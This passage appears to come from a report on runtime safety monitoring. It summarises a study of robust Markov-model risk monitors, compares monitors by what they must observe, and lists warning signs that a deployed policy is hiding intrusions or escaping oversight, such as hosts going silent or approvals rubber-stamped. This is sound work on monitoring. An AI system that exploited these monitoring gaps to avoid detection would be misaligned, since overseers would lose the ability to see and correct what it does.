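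*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for systems with hidden states. The monitor learns a range for each transition probability from simulated runs, then uses sensor readings alone to estimate the risk of an upcoming violation. It reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. The ranges stay wide in rarely visited states, so the monitor overestimates the risk there, whereas a model with single probabilities sometimes badly underestimated it. On the smaller benchmarks, such as a simulated aircraft landing near ground traffic, the monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than two methods that learned directly from the data. On the largest benchmarks, every method's estimates were far from the correct values, or training did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that violations were too rare, which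 would also be a problem in security.

The monitors differ mainly in what they must observe:

| Monitor | What it must observe | Can a company supply this for hidden intrusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate from random inspections | The true state of randomly chosen hosts | Yes, if inspections are thorough |
| Few labels plus predictions | The same, and ordinary data from all hosts | Yes, on the same condition |
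| Test of a probability model | Everything whose probability the monitor tests | Only for visible data such as alerts |
| Test of a safety certificate | The state at every step | No, unless the certificate uses only visible quantities |
| Learned estimate of risk | True states in training, sensor readings in use | Yes, if the simulator is realistic |

### Warning signs after release

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026), a conceptual paper, proposes that a monitor should never conclude that something did not happen merely because nobody observed it, and that later records should not erase earlier evidence. A company that follows these rules can look for signs such as these:

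- Reported incidents fall after the policy has reduced investigation.
- Random inspections find more intruders than the incident reports would suggest.
- Outsiders or attackers are the first to notice a growing share of breaches.
- Hosts stop sending logs after the policy acts on them.
- A monitor stays silent while the number of inspections behind it shrinks.
- The policy often takes actions that were rare in the tests.
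- People approve nearly every request within seconds.
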